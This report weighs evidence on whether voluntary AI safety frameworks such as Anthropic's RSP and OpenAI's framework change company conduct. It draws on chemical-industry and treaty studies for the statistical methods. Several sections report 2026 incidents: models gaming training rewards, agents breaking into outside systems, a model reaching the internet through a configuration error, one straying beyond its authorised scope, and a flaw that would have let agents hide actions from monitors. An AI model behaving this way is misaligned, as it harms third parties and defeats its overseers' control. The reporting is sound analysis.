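Earlier versions of the RSP also made a much more demanding commitment, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood the later safeguards to include protecting model weights from government-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve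 it in time without pausing, potentially for years, or severely restricting how the models were used. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which concludes that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible".

In version 3.0 of the RSP, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It also turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that it would otherwise fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to keep it, much as Karnofsky predicts for a company that makes promises for appearances. But he also considers Anthropic sincere, so knowing that a company dropped a promise isn't enough to tell whether it meant it.

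The rest of the policy held up better. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and that the new version commits it to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, even though the filters use computing power and sometimes annoy customers. A commitment can constrain a company up to a point. If breaking a promise would cost a company $10 million in lost trust, it will keep the promise when doing so costs $5 million, but not when it costs $500 million. Anthropic's record fits this pattern, but it would look the same if the company had wanted the filters anyway and had never wanted to pause.

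The old commitment always had an escape clause, which is one reply to critics of the change. In the first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival that was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. METR's original proposal for such policies had also recommended some flexibility of this kind. GovAI was less worried than others about the loss of the pause commitment, partly because of this clause and partly because it had never expected Anthropic to pause.

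The clause makes the change smaller on paper than it appeared. But a promise constrains a company largely through what people believe it has promised. GovAI says Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for this impression. The critic who replied to his post recalls more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees described the RSP as binding. People who believed them lost trust in the company in February 2026, and Anthropic went ahead with the change anyway.

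GovAI came to view version 3.0 more favourably as it studied the text. It concluded that being honest about constraints is better than making a promise the company won't keep, and it welcomed the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. It remained concerned that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

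Version 3.0 may eventually help show how the old policy worked. Karnofsky thinks the threat of a pause did little, and that most of the RSP's force came from everyone at the company knowing that a goal was public and that its leaders supported it. The new policy keeps public goals, in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, but removes the threat. If he is right, Anthropic should make progress as quickly as before. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, but these required only that it launch some ambitious security projects and finish an internal report on data retention. A better test will be whether it achieves harder goals, such as developing a largely automated method of attacking its own models that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty.

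### The retreat at other companies

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause. They judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, although one reviewer blamed Anthropic for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a model with a "critical" level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. However, Anthropic had broadened its own escape clause six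 months before OpenAI's change.

These companies compete with one another, faced the same loss of political interest in regulation, and read one another's policies, so their four retreats are not independent tests of whether commitments hold.

A promise that is conditional on rivals' behaviour can still be useful, since the pledges that changed conduct in Han and colleagues' model were also conditional. But under the frameworks, a company decides for itself whether a rival's behaviour releases it from its promise, so a company that wants to proceed has a reason to look for a careless rival.

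### What triggered the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work in 2026, after they had weakened their promises to pause. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe a policy like the RSP would cause any leading company to unilaterally pause or significantly slow development. The pauses count against his prediction only if such a policy caused them.

Several involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for success.

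| When in 2026 | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training | The model had begun to game its rewards |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Flawed tasks were outpacing its checks |
| By 20 July | OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure that its tests had missed |
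| By mid-August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and the hacking ability of a new model, Astra |
| 7 August | OpenAI paused work on Astra that lacked stricter security | It could not rule out that Astra had crossed a threshold in its framework |
| After the July disclosures | Anthropic paused some tests and, for several weeks, riskier training tasks | Its models' break-ins during tests |
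| 20 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A model had gained limited internet access |

OpenAI gave more than one explanation for its two-week pause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, mentions both the Hugging Face incident and Astra. The same day, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause came after the incident and allowed it to strengthen its training systems.

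The dates make the incident the more likely reason for the pause. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, the highest level in its framework. Its announcement of 18 August described the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, so that conclusion could not have triggered it. Early test results may still have contributed.

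The framework more plausibly led to the measures of 7 August. OpenAI announced them the day after reaching its conclusion, and they applied to Astra, which had not been involved in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

After the incident, OpenAI required its new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools in training or tests. From 7 August it also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any other purpose. This extra requirement for Astra is a rough but plausible estimate of what the framework added. OpenAI had just lost control of some agents and might have taken special care with its most capable hacking model anyway, but the threshold set a specific date for doing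 so.

OpenAI also deserves credit for announcing the problem, because the announcement delayed its own product. Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic to make the opposite judgement. Still, the delay was short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and said its safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The existing one relied mainly on capability thresholds, while the company's recent troubles concerned how its models behaved and how well it had contained them. A framework can't prompt a pause over a danger that its users aren't testing for. In July, before it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI had already found that its standard pre-release tests missed some failures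 in a model that works on tasks for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes these failures.

The effect of outside pressure is harder to separate from that of the incident, because the incident caused much of the pressure. Forlini reports that leading safety experts signed a public letter after the hack calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development, and OpenAI adopted the letter's word "pacing". A page from the Office of Rep. Lieu shows that American lawmakers were calling for measures such as an AI Kill Switch Act in August. OpenAI may have hoped that a voluntary pause would make such laws seem less necessary. But the pause was more than a gesture. OpenAI says it delayed research at great cost, and that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

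Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A capability threshold probably does not explain this decision, since OpenAI released the original Astra even though it had crossed the highest one. The company had praised the original Astra for staying within its scope, which mattered more to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

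### Anthropic's pauses without a promise

Anthropic paused some of its work about six months after dropping its commitment to do so. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the pauses to the break-ins by its models and does not say that the RSP required them. The company had said on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), most of the paused training had resumed by 1 September, but some of the riskiest tasks were still on hold.

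Anthropic's actions earlier in the year are even better evidence of prior intention, because they came before any of the publicised incidents. During the freeze in April, it found problems in more than 10% of its training tasks, including some that a model could pass by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. None of this depended on a promise to pause. But a business also has commercial reasons to take these steps, since a model that cheats in training makes a worse product and stolen weights would help competitors.

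Anthropic suspects that its checks on training tasks prevented worse incidents. In a related experiment, it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that invited cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and none of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. This is evidence that cheating in training can make a model dangerous, but the experiment exaggerates what would happen at a company without the checks, because an ordinary training run would also contain many sound tasks.

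The April effort missed safety tests run by outside companies, where the three break-ins occurred. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own logs, and Anthropic then strengthened its controls on those tests. In this case, a rival's accident seems to have changed Anthropic's conduct more directly than Anthropic's own policy did.

OpenAI's September pause followed the same course. The company stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

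Outsiders have confirmed only part of this work. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* notes that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

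## Statistical corrections for self-selection: chemical plants and treaties

Researchers who study factories and governments cannot observe intentions any better than those who study AI companies, but they have far more cases. Economists and political scientists have used many years of records from thousands of chemical plants and more than a hundred governments to estimate how adopters of a practice would have fared without it. Each of these estimates depends on an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm.

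### A safety code without penalties

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety code that all its members had to adopt. The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, in areas such as pollution, accidents and emergency plans.

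The code resembled today's AI safety frameworks in several ways. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Until 2002 the association did not require outside auditors to check the results. It could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members have cut emissions of sulphur oxides by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%. These figures compare members only with their own past, so they don't show whether companies outside the programme did better or worse.

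*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) made that comparison for the programme's early years. It used the emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, had reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and type. Members of the programme owned about a third of the plants.

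The companies that joined were already dirtier than their competitors. They were also larger and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known they were by asking business students whether they recognised each company's name or brands. A dirty company had more to gain from advice on cutting pollution, and from looking responsible if something went wrong. This is the opposite of the selection people usually suspect at AI companies. A simple comparison of pollution levels would have made the programme look harmful even if it had no effect.

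King and Lenox instead compared how fast companies improved. They used regression to estimate the difference between members and non-members after allowing for size, fame, focus on chemicals and existing pollution. Members improved more slowly than comparable non-members. This result is only reliable if members and non-members that matched on these characteristics would have improved equally fast without the programme. If members had old equipment that was hard to clean up, for example, they would have improved more slowly anyway.

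King and Lenox also used *fixed effects* to allow for such hidden differences. This method compares each company with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything about the company that stays the same, such as a lasting culture of caution. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But the estimate depended on the few companies that joined late or left early, because companies that belonged to the programme throughout had no change in membership to study. The estimate would also be misleading if a company joined because it had just hired a more careful chief executive, since fixed effects cannot remove the influence of an intention that changes at the same time as membership.

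### Comparing changes over time

*Difference in differences* also compares changes, but uses non-adopters to estimate what would have happened to adopters without the practice. Suppose adopters go from 30 failures a year to 20 after they take up a practice, while other companies go from 40 to 36. The adopters' failures fell by 10 and the others' by 4, so the estimate is that the practice prevented 6 failures a year. It doesn't matter that the adopters started with fewer failures.

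The method depends on the *parallel-trends assumption*, that without the practice, adopters' failures would have changed by as much as the other companies' did. Suppose future adopters were already cutting their failures by 6 a year and other companies by 2. If those trends continue for two years, the adopters' failures fall by 12 and the others' by 4, so the estimated effect of the practice is a reduction of 8 failures, even if it did nothing. Careful companies could easily produce this pattern, because they may improve faster as well as start from a better position.

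Researchers can check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before the practice began. This check would expose the problem in the example, but it can't show what would have happened afterwards without the practice. A company might adopt a practice just as its leaders become more worried about safety, and then improve faster for both reasons.

King and Lenox made a comparison of this kind using each group's *speed* of improvement before and after 1990, so the two groups did not need to improve at the same pace. In the example, the speeds stay at 6 and 2, so this method correctly shows no effect from the useless practice. In the chemical industry, non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace.

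This is evidence against the programme, but it also assumes that both groups would have sped up equally without it. Members may already have made the cheapest improvements. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them. If so, the programme reduced non-members' pollution, which makes its effect on members look worse. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and comparing members with non-members cannot show how much of that fall the programme caused.

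The data on plant size were also unreliable. King and Lenox reconstructed some of the figures from companies' reports of how much their output had changed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80, and errors like these can hide a real effect.

### Looking for an outside push

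Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the effect of companies' reasons for joining. They followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001 and measured *pollution intensity*, meaning toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger needed an *instrumental variable*, something that makes a company more likely to join but affects a plant's pollution only through membership. Companies join as a whole, so one plant's membership depends partly on conditions at the company's other plants. For example, if local rules or political pressure force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper or more useful for the whole company. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there.

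Suppose 60% of plants whose sister plants face strict rules belong to the programme, compared with 40% of other plants. Suppose also that the plants with strictly regulated sister plants average 1 fewer failure a year. If the rules affect these plants only by making their owners join, the extra 20 percentage points of membership account for the whole difference. Membership therefore prevents an average of 1 / 0.2 = 5 failures a year at each plant that joined because of the rules.

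But suppose the company also learned a technique from complying with the strict rules, and using it prevented half a failure at each plant. Membership then accounts for only the other half, and its true effect is 2.5, so the rules' small direct effect has doubled the estimate. An instrument that barely affects membership is especially risky because the calculation divides by that small effect, which magnifies any such error.

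In the real study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used several instruments at once. For companies with more than one plant, they included how strictly regulators limited pollution at the other plants, what the neighbourhoods around them were like, and how dirty their industries were. For all companies, they used the share of plants in the same line of business that belonged to the programme, whether the company had been a member the year before, and whether it had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

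The conclusion changed with each method. Between 1990 and 2000, average pollution intensity fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% a year among others, which seems to favour the programme. In an ordinary regression, however, members' plants polluted about 27% more than non-members' plants with similar characteristics and the same pollution the year before. The two results can differ because a few extremely dirty plants can dominate an average, while the regression measures proportional differences between plants.

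With the instruments, the 27% shrank to about 5%, and to 3% among companies with several plants. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. If the instruments are sound, most of the apparent harm was therefore a selection effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger think companies that struggled to cut pollution joined to look greener. When they let the programme's effect vary between periods, members' pollution intensity was 7–9% higher in several specifications, which would cancel more than a year of the average plant's progress. These estimates were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually require.

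The results do not support the view that Responsible Care reduced pollution. In the main analysis, the largest reduction within the 95% confidence interval was 2%. It is less clear whether the programme made pollution worse. By 2013 the same researchers had extended their data to 3,278 plants and no longer listed the previous year's membership among their instruments. They put the increase in pollution at about 15%.

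Previous membership is a questionable instrument. A company that worried about its reputation last year probably still does, so its past membership may reflect the same hidden motive that the method is supposed to correct for. The instruments based on other plants are more convincing, but they fail if a company that develops a cleaner process in New Jersey also uses it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that their different instruments gave compatible answers, which is reassuring unless all the instruments are biased in the same direction.

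They also estimated what would have happened if the 884 plants outside the programme in 1999 had joined. They were confident that 377 would have polluted more and 17 would have polluted less. But the calculation assumes that reluctant companies would respond to membership as volunteers did, and a lawmaker who wants to make a voluntary code compulsory needs to know whether that is true.

### Fewer accidents, perhaps

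Responsible Care may have been better at preventing accidents, which were the reason for creating it. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents at work that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. To correct for self-selection, they used regulatory pressure over pollution as an instrument, because it could persuade a company to join but should not affect accidents directly. They estimated that membership cut accidents by about 3 a year per 100 plants, or 69%.

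They also tried *matching*, which pairs each member's plant with a non-member's plant that has similar measured characteristics. This gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the earlier estimate. The difference could mean that the plants most prone to accidents joined for reasons the data do not record, so matching understated the benefit. Or the instrument might be flawed, because pressure over pollution could lead a company to replace old pipes, and new pipes leak less whether or not the company belongs to a safety programme.

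Both estimates could be right, because they concern different companies. The instrument gives the effect on the persuadables, which joined because of regulatory pressure. Matching gives the average effect on members that have a comparable non-member, including companies that would have joined anyway. The effect on persuadables is more relevant to an AI safety law meant to change the conduct of companies that would not change without pressure.

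The contrast between accidents and pollution is a reason not to judge a safety framework by one outcome. A chemical company might focus on preventing explosions and neglect its emissions. An AI company could similarly improve its protections against bioweapons while its agents become harder to control.

### A model of the decision to sign

Without a convincing instrument, researchers can try to model the hidden reasons for joining. In research on treaties, the best-known dispute over this approach concerns Article VIII of the agreement that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that sign this article promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar transactions.

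Signatories keep this promise fairly well. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and other countries in 76%, a gap of 50 percentage points. In 2000, Beth Simmons controlled for measured differences such as economic growth and foreign currency reserves, and estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

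von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, suspected that hidden differences explained much of what remained. The IMF usually encouraged countries to lift their restrictions first and sign afterwards. Among countries that signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the four years before they did so. A difference-in-differences study that began four years before signing would credit the treaty with a change that had mostly happened already, unless governments lifted restrictions because they expected to sign.

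Von Stein's *selection model* has three equations. One predicts whether a country will sign, another whether a signatory will restrict payments, and the third whether a non-signatory will. Each includes measured conditions and a remainder for everything unmeasured, such as a government's commitment to open markets. The model estimates whether the remainders are related, meaning whether countries with stronger unmeasured reasons to sign also have stronger unmeasured reasons to avoid restrictions.

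The model can estimate the effect of hidden reasons because some countries sign even though their measured conditions make signing unlikely. If a country with a 10% chance of signing does sign, its hidden reasons must be among the strongest 10% for countries in that position. If hidden reasons follow a bell curve, those of such signatories will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. For signatories that had a 90% chance, the average will be only about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the unlikely signatories also restrict payments less than their measured conditions predict, the model attributes the difference to their hidden reasons rather than to the treaty.

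Von Stein found such a relationship among signatories. Among non-signatories it was weaker and could have been due to chance. She then calculated how likely an average non-signatory was to restrict payments, first as it was and then as if it had signed. The difference is the treaty's estimated effect after removing selection. Signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it had lifted its restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII mostly screens countries and does little to constrain them.

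### The reply

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, object that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. If breaking a promise damages a government's reputation, governments that expect to break it will not sign, so evidence that a treaty screens is not evidence that it fails to constrain. They also argue that a government may lift its restrictions before signing to be sure it can comply, in which case the treaty would have partly caused a change that came before the signing.

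Von Stein had anticipated this last argument. She pointed out that countries were less likely to have restrictions in the year they signed than in later years, which is odd if they were trying to build a lasting reputation. The pattern fits the simpler explanation that the IMF seldom let a country sign while it had restrictions in place. But some governments may still have prepared because of the treaty, and her data don't show how many.

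Simmons and Hopkins also dispute Von Stein's statistics. Her model works only if the hidden reasons follow the joint bell curve it specifies, and nobody can check this because the reasons are hidden. Its estimates are more reliable when it includes a variable that affects signing but not restrictions, for the same reason that an instrument must have no direct effect. Von Stein included several variables only in the equation for signing, but Simmons and Hopkins say she gave no theoretical reason to think any of them met this condition.

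They also identified a more technical fault. Von Stein had included a marker for all the years after a country signed. The marker predicts signing perfectly, because every marked observation is a signatory, and with a perfect predictor the method cannot produce a correct estimate, however much data it receives. The model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 99.9999%.

Simmons and Hopkins also asked how much of the drop from 27 to 13 points was due to selection. Von Stein had changed other parts of the analysis too, including how it allowed for the time since a country last restricted payments. When they kept her other choices but removed the correction for hidden selection, the estimate a year after the last restriction rose only from 13 to 16 points. Most of the difference between the two studies therefore came from modelling choices unrelated to selection. The comparison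 doesn't show that hidden selection is small, because it relies on a model that Simmons and Hopkins consider unsound.

Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching. For each of 66 countries that signed Article VIII, they looked for a similar country that had not signed, among 1,634 six-year stretches of other countries' histories. Most of these were poor comparisons, because the signatories' average probability of signing, based on measured conditions, was about 43%, while the candidates' was about 2%. They required the two countries in each pair to have restricted payments equally often in the previous four years and to have a similar probability of signing. They also tried to measure political will, using signs such as membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital. They found adequate matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 countries, depending on how they filled in missing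 data.

In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than matched non-signatories, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points.

| Comparison | Reduction in the probability of restrictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All signatories against all others | 50 |
| Simmons's regression in 2000 | Up to 27 |
| von Stein's selection model | 13 in the first year, then almost none |
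| The same model without the correction for hidden selection | 16 in the first year, then about 2 |
| Simmons and Hopkins's matching | 24 in the year after signing |

The matching result applies to a group of signatories that was not typical. In one of the matched samples, 66% of the countries still had restrictions in the year before they signed. Among signatories in general, the share had fallen to 31% by the end of the four years before signing. Matching left out many countries that had already lifted their restrictions, because hardly any non-signatories resembled them. The treaty may have constrained governments that still had restrictions when they signed, and had little effect on those that had already lifted them.

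The main dispute is still whether governments that signed had more political will than the non-signers they were matched with, in ways that trade membership and open capital markets do not reveal. Simmons and Hopkins concede that matching assumes there are no such hidden differences. They suggest that scholars study the matched pairs closely to learn why one country signed and the other did not. This would be slow, but it could uncover reasons that researchers could then measure.

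### How strong hidden intention would have to be

When researchers cannot measure an intention, they can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong it would have to be to explain their result. The simplest version uses the formula from the invented industry, in which the selection effect equals the effect of the intention on the outcome multiplied by how much more common the intention is among adopters.

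The same calculation can be applied to the matched treaty data. Suppose 70% of the signatories had a strong hidden commitment to open markets, against 30% of their matches, a difference of 0.4. To explain the whole estimate of 24 points, this commitment would have to make a country 24 / 0.4 = 60 points less likely to restrict payments. That is a very large effect, especially as the matching had already accounted for several signs of political will. But the confidence interval extends down to 4 points, so the result would become statistically indistinguishable from zero if the commitment reduced the likelihood of restrictions by only 10 points. The point estimate is therefore fairly robust, but there are too few data to rule out that the treaty had no effect.

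Sensitivity analysis can't show how strong the hidden intention is, so researchers often compare the strength it would need to explain away the result with the strength of something they can measure. If an AI company's size changes its failure rate by 5 and hidden intention would have to change it by 40, selection is unlikely to explain the whole result. If intention would have to change it by only 6, the result deserves little confidence. The comparison can mislead when intention affects the failure rate much more than anything researchers have measured, as it may in AI safety.

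### Which companies follow through

The average effect of a voluntary programme can hide large differences between companies. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had committed to policing their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through.

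For AI, this suggests that a framework would achieve more at a company that inspectors visit regularly, and that a company that adopts one only to escape a penalty may do little with it. In discussing Responsible Care, King and Lenox similarly argued that self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can punish companies for neglecting it. But regulators choose which facilities to watch, and those facilities may differ from others in other ways, so random inspections would give stronger evidence.

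The finding about poor compliers also undermines the common hope that voluntary codes will reform the worst companies. It is consistent with Karnofsky's view that safety policies depend on people who take them seriously. However, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the dirtiest members of Responsible Care were the most likely to benefit, perhaps because they had the most to learn from others. A company that lacks knowledge may gain more from a code than one that lacks motivation, although both have a bad record when they join.

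### What could work with a dozen AI companies

Instrumental variables and selection models are not feasible for comparing AI companies. Even with 2,735 chemical plants, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction in pollution to a 12% increase. With a dozen companies, the interval would include almost any effect. It is also hard to think of anything that pushes an AI company to adopt a framework without directly affecting its safety. Pressure from customers or governments, for example, could lead a company to improve its safeguards whether or not it had a framework.

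Matching whole companies would also fail, because those without frameworks, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, differ too much from Anthropic and OpenAI in their home country, their resources and how they release their models. Researchers could instead compare individual models of similar capability, but models from the same company share its staff and culture, so a hundred models from twelve companies are not a hundred independent cases.

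Sensitivity analysis can show how large a selection effect would have to be to explain a result, without data from extra companies. In the study of the White House commitments, members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 34 points higher on average than other signatories. If 90% of members and 30% of the others already had a strong intention to be careful, that intention would have to add about 57 points to a company's score to explain the whole gap, which is more than the 47-point difference between OpenAI and Inflection. Intention could still explain the gap if it differed more between the two groups, or if money accounted for part of the gap. With a calculation like this, anyone who credits the Forum, or dismisses it, would at least have to say how large they think the selection effect is.

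Difference in differences is more promising, especially within a company. Anthropic's classifiers cover bioweapons but not fraud. Suppose testers attack models released before and after the classifiers were introduced, and their success rate falls from 60% to 10% on bioweapons but only from 60% to 40% on fraud. The extra fall of 30 points is an estimate of what the classifiers added, because general improvements in training should affect both subjects. Testers would need access to retired models, including several from before the change, to check that the two success rates had been moving in parallel.

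This would measure the effect of the filter rather than of the policy that required it. To study the policy itself, researchers could list the security and safety improvements a company is considering just before it adopts a framework, then check whether the projects the framework requires speed up more than others of similar cost and urgency. If they do, the framework probably made a difference. Karnofsky's complaint that Anthropic put limits on outgoing data ahead of many smaller security improvements suggests that such an effect exists.

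This comparison could involve dozens of projects at each company, but it would still mislead if the company had picked projects for its framework that were about to speed up anyway. This is the old problem of promises that require little. Researchers would therefore need the company's budgets, staffing plans and target dates from before drafting began. They would also need to know what happened to the projects left out, since a framework that only moved engineers from one safety project to another would look effective in this test. Only the companies have these records, so an auditor with access to them could learn more than an outsider with a better statistical method.

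## Laws and thresholds as natural experiments

Chemical companies and governments chose whether to join the schemes that researchers studied. A law removes some of that choice. If every AI developer above a certain size has to publish a safety framework, hurried developers must publish one too, and researchers can observe what a framework does at companies that would not have volunteered (the persuadables and never-adopters in the invented industry). Economists call such a law a *natural experiment* when it applies to some companies and not others for reasons unrelated to how careful they meant to be.

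### Four laws and their thresholds

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that researchers might use in this way. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish basic facts about each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If a developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, the developer must also publish a framework, comply with it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk whenever it releases a model.

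New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. So does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), at least in the version that the state's Senate passed. The European Union's AI Act places duties on all developers of general-purpose models (summarised in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026) and further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes such a risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

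| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Duties a study could use | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | Framework; risk summary for each new model; incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; public list of the developers that register | 1 January 2027 |
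| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California | As in New York, without the list; yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data for all general-purpose models; risk management for the riskiest | August 2025 |

At the start of December 2026, New York's and Illinois's laws were a month from taking effect. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of the bill's sponsors proposed letting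 stricter state laws stand.

### Companies just above and just below a threshold

A *regression discontinuity* design compares companies just above a cut-off, here $500 million, with those just below it. A developer that earned $510 million last year should be much like one that earned $490 million, except that the law requires only the first to publish a framework. The outcome could be how much an attacker must spend to get past each company's safeguards, as in FAR.AI's tests, or the number of serious failures.

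Imagine hundreds of developers whose failures decline steadily as their revenue rises, because richer companies can afford more testing. Among companies below the threshold, the trend reaches 30 failures per 100 releases at $500 million. Among companies above it, the trend starts at 24. If R is last year's revenue in millions of dollars and Y is the number of failures, the effect of the law at the threshold is

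lim(R↑500) E[Y | R] − lim(R↓500) E[Y | R] = 30 − 24 = 6

The arrows mean that revenue approaches 500 from below and from above. Richer companies are safer in this example even without the law, but that doesn't affect the comparison, because their advantage grows gradually and only the law changes abruptly at $500 million.

California sets thresholds for both training compute and revenue. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations have to report incidents whatever their revenue, but only those above the revenue threshold also need a framework and risk summaries. Comparing developers just below and just above the revenue threshold would therefore separate the effects of these two requirements from those of the other duties.

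In reality, there are hardly any companies to compare. Because revenue includes affiliates, a small laboratory inside a rich company is far above the threshold, and only independent start-ups are likely to be near it. Suppose there were two on each side. In the invented industry, half the companies have 20 failures per 100 releases without the practice and half have 50, so the standard deviation is 15. The difference between the averages of two pairs of such companies also has a standard deviation of 15, so it could easily be as large as 29 by chance, while the practice prevents at most 15 failures per 100 releases. Including larger companies would give more data, but it would mean comparing start-ups with companies like Google.

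Even with enough companies, the result would apply only to those with revenue near $500 million. It would not show what a framework does at OpenAI, which is much larger and whose models probably matter more for catastrophic risk.

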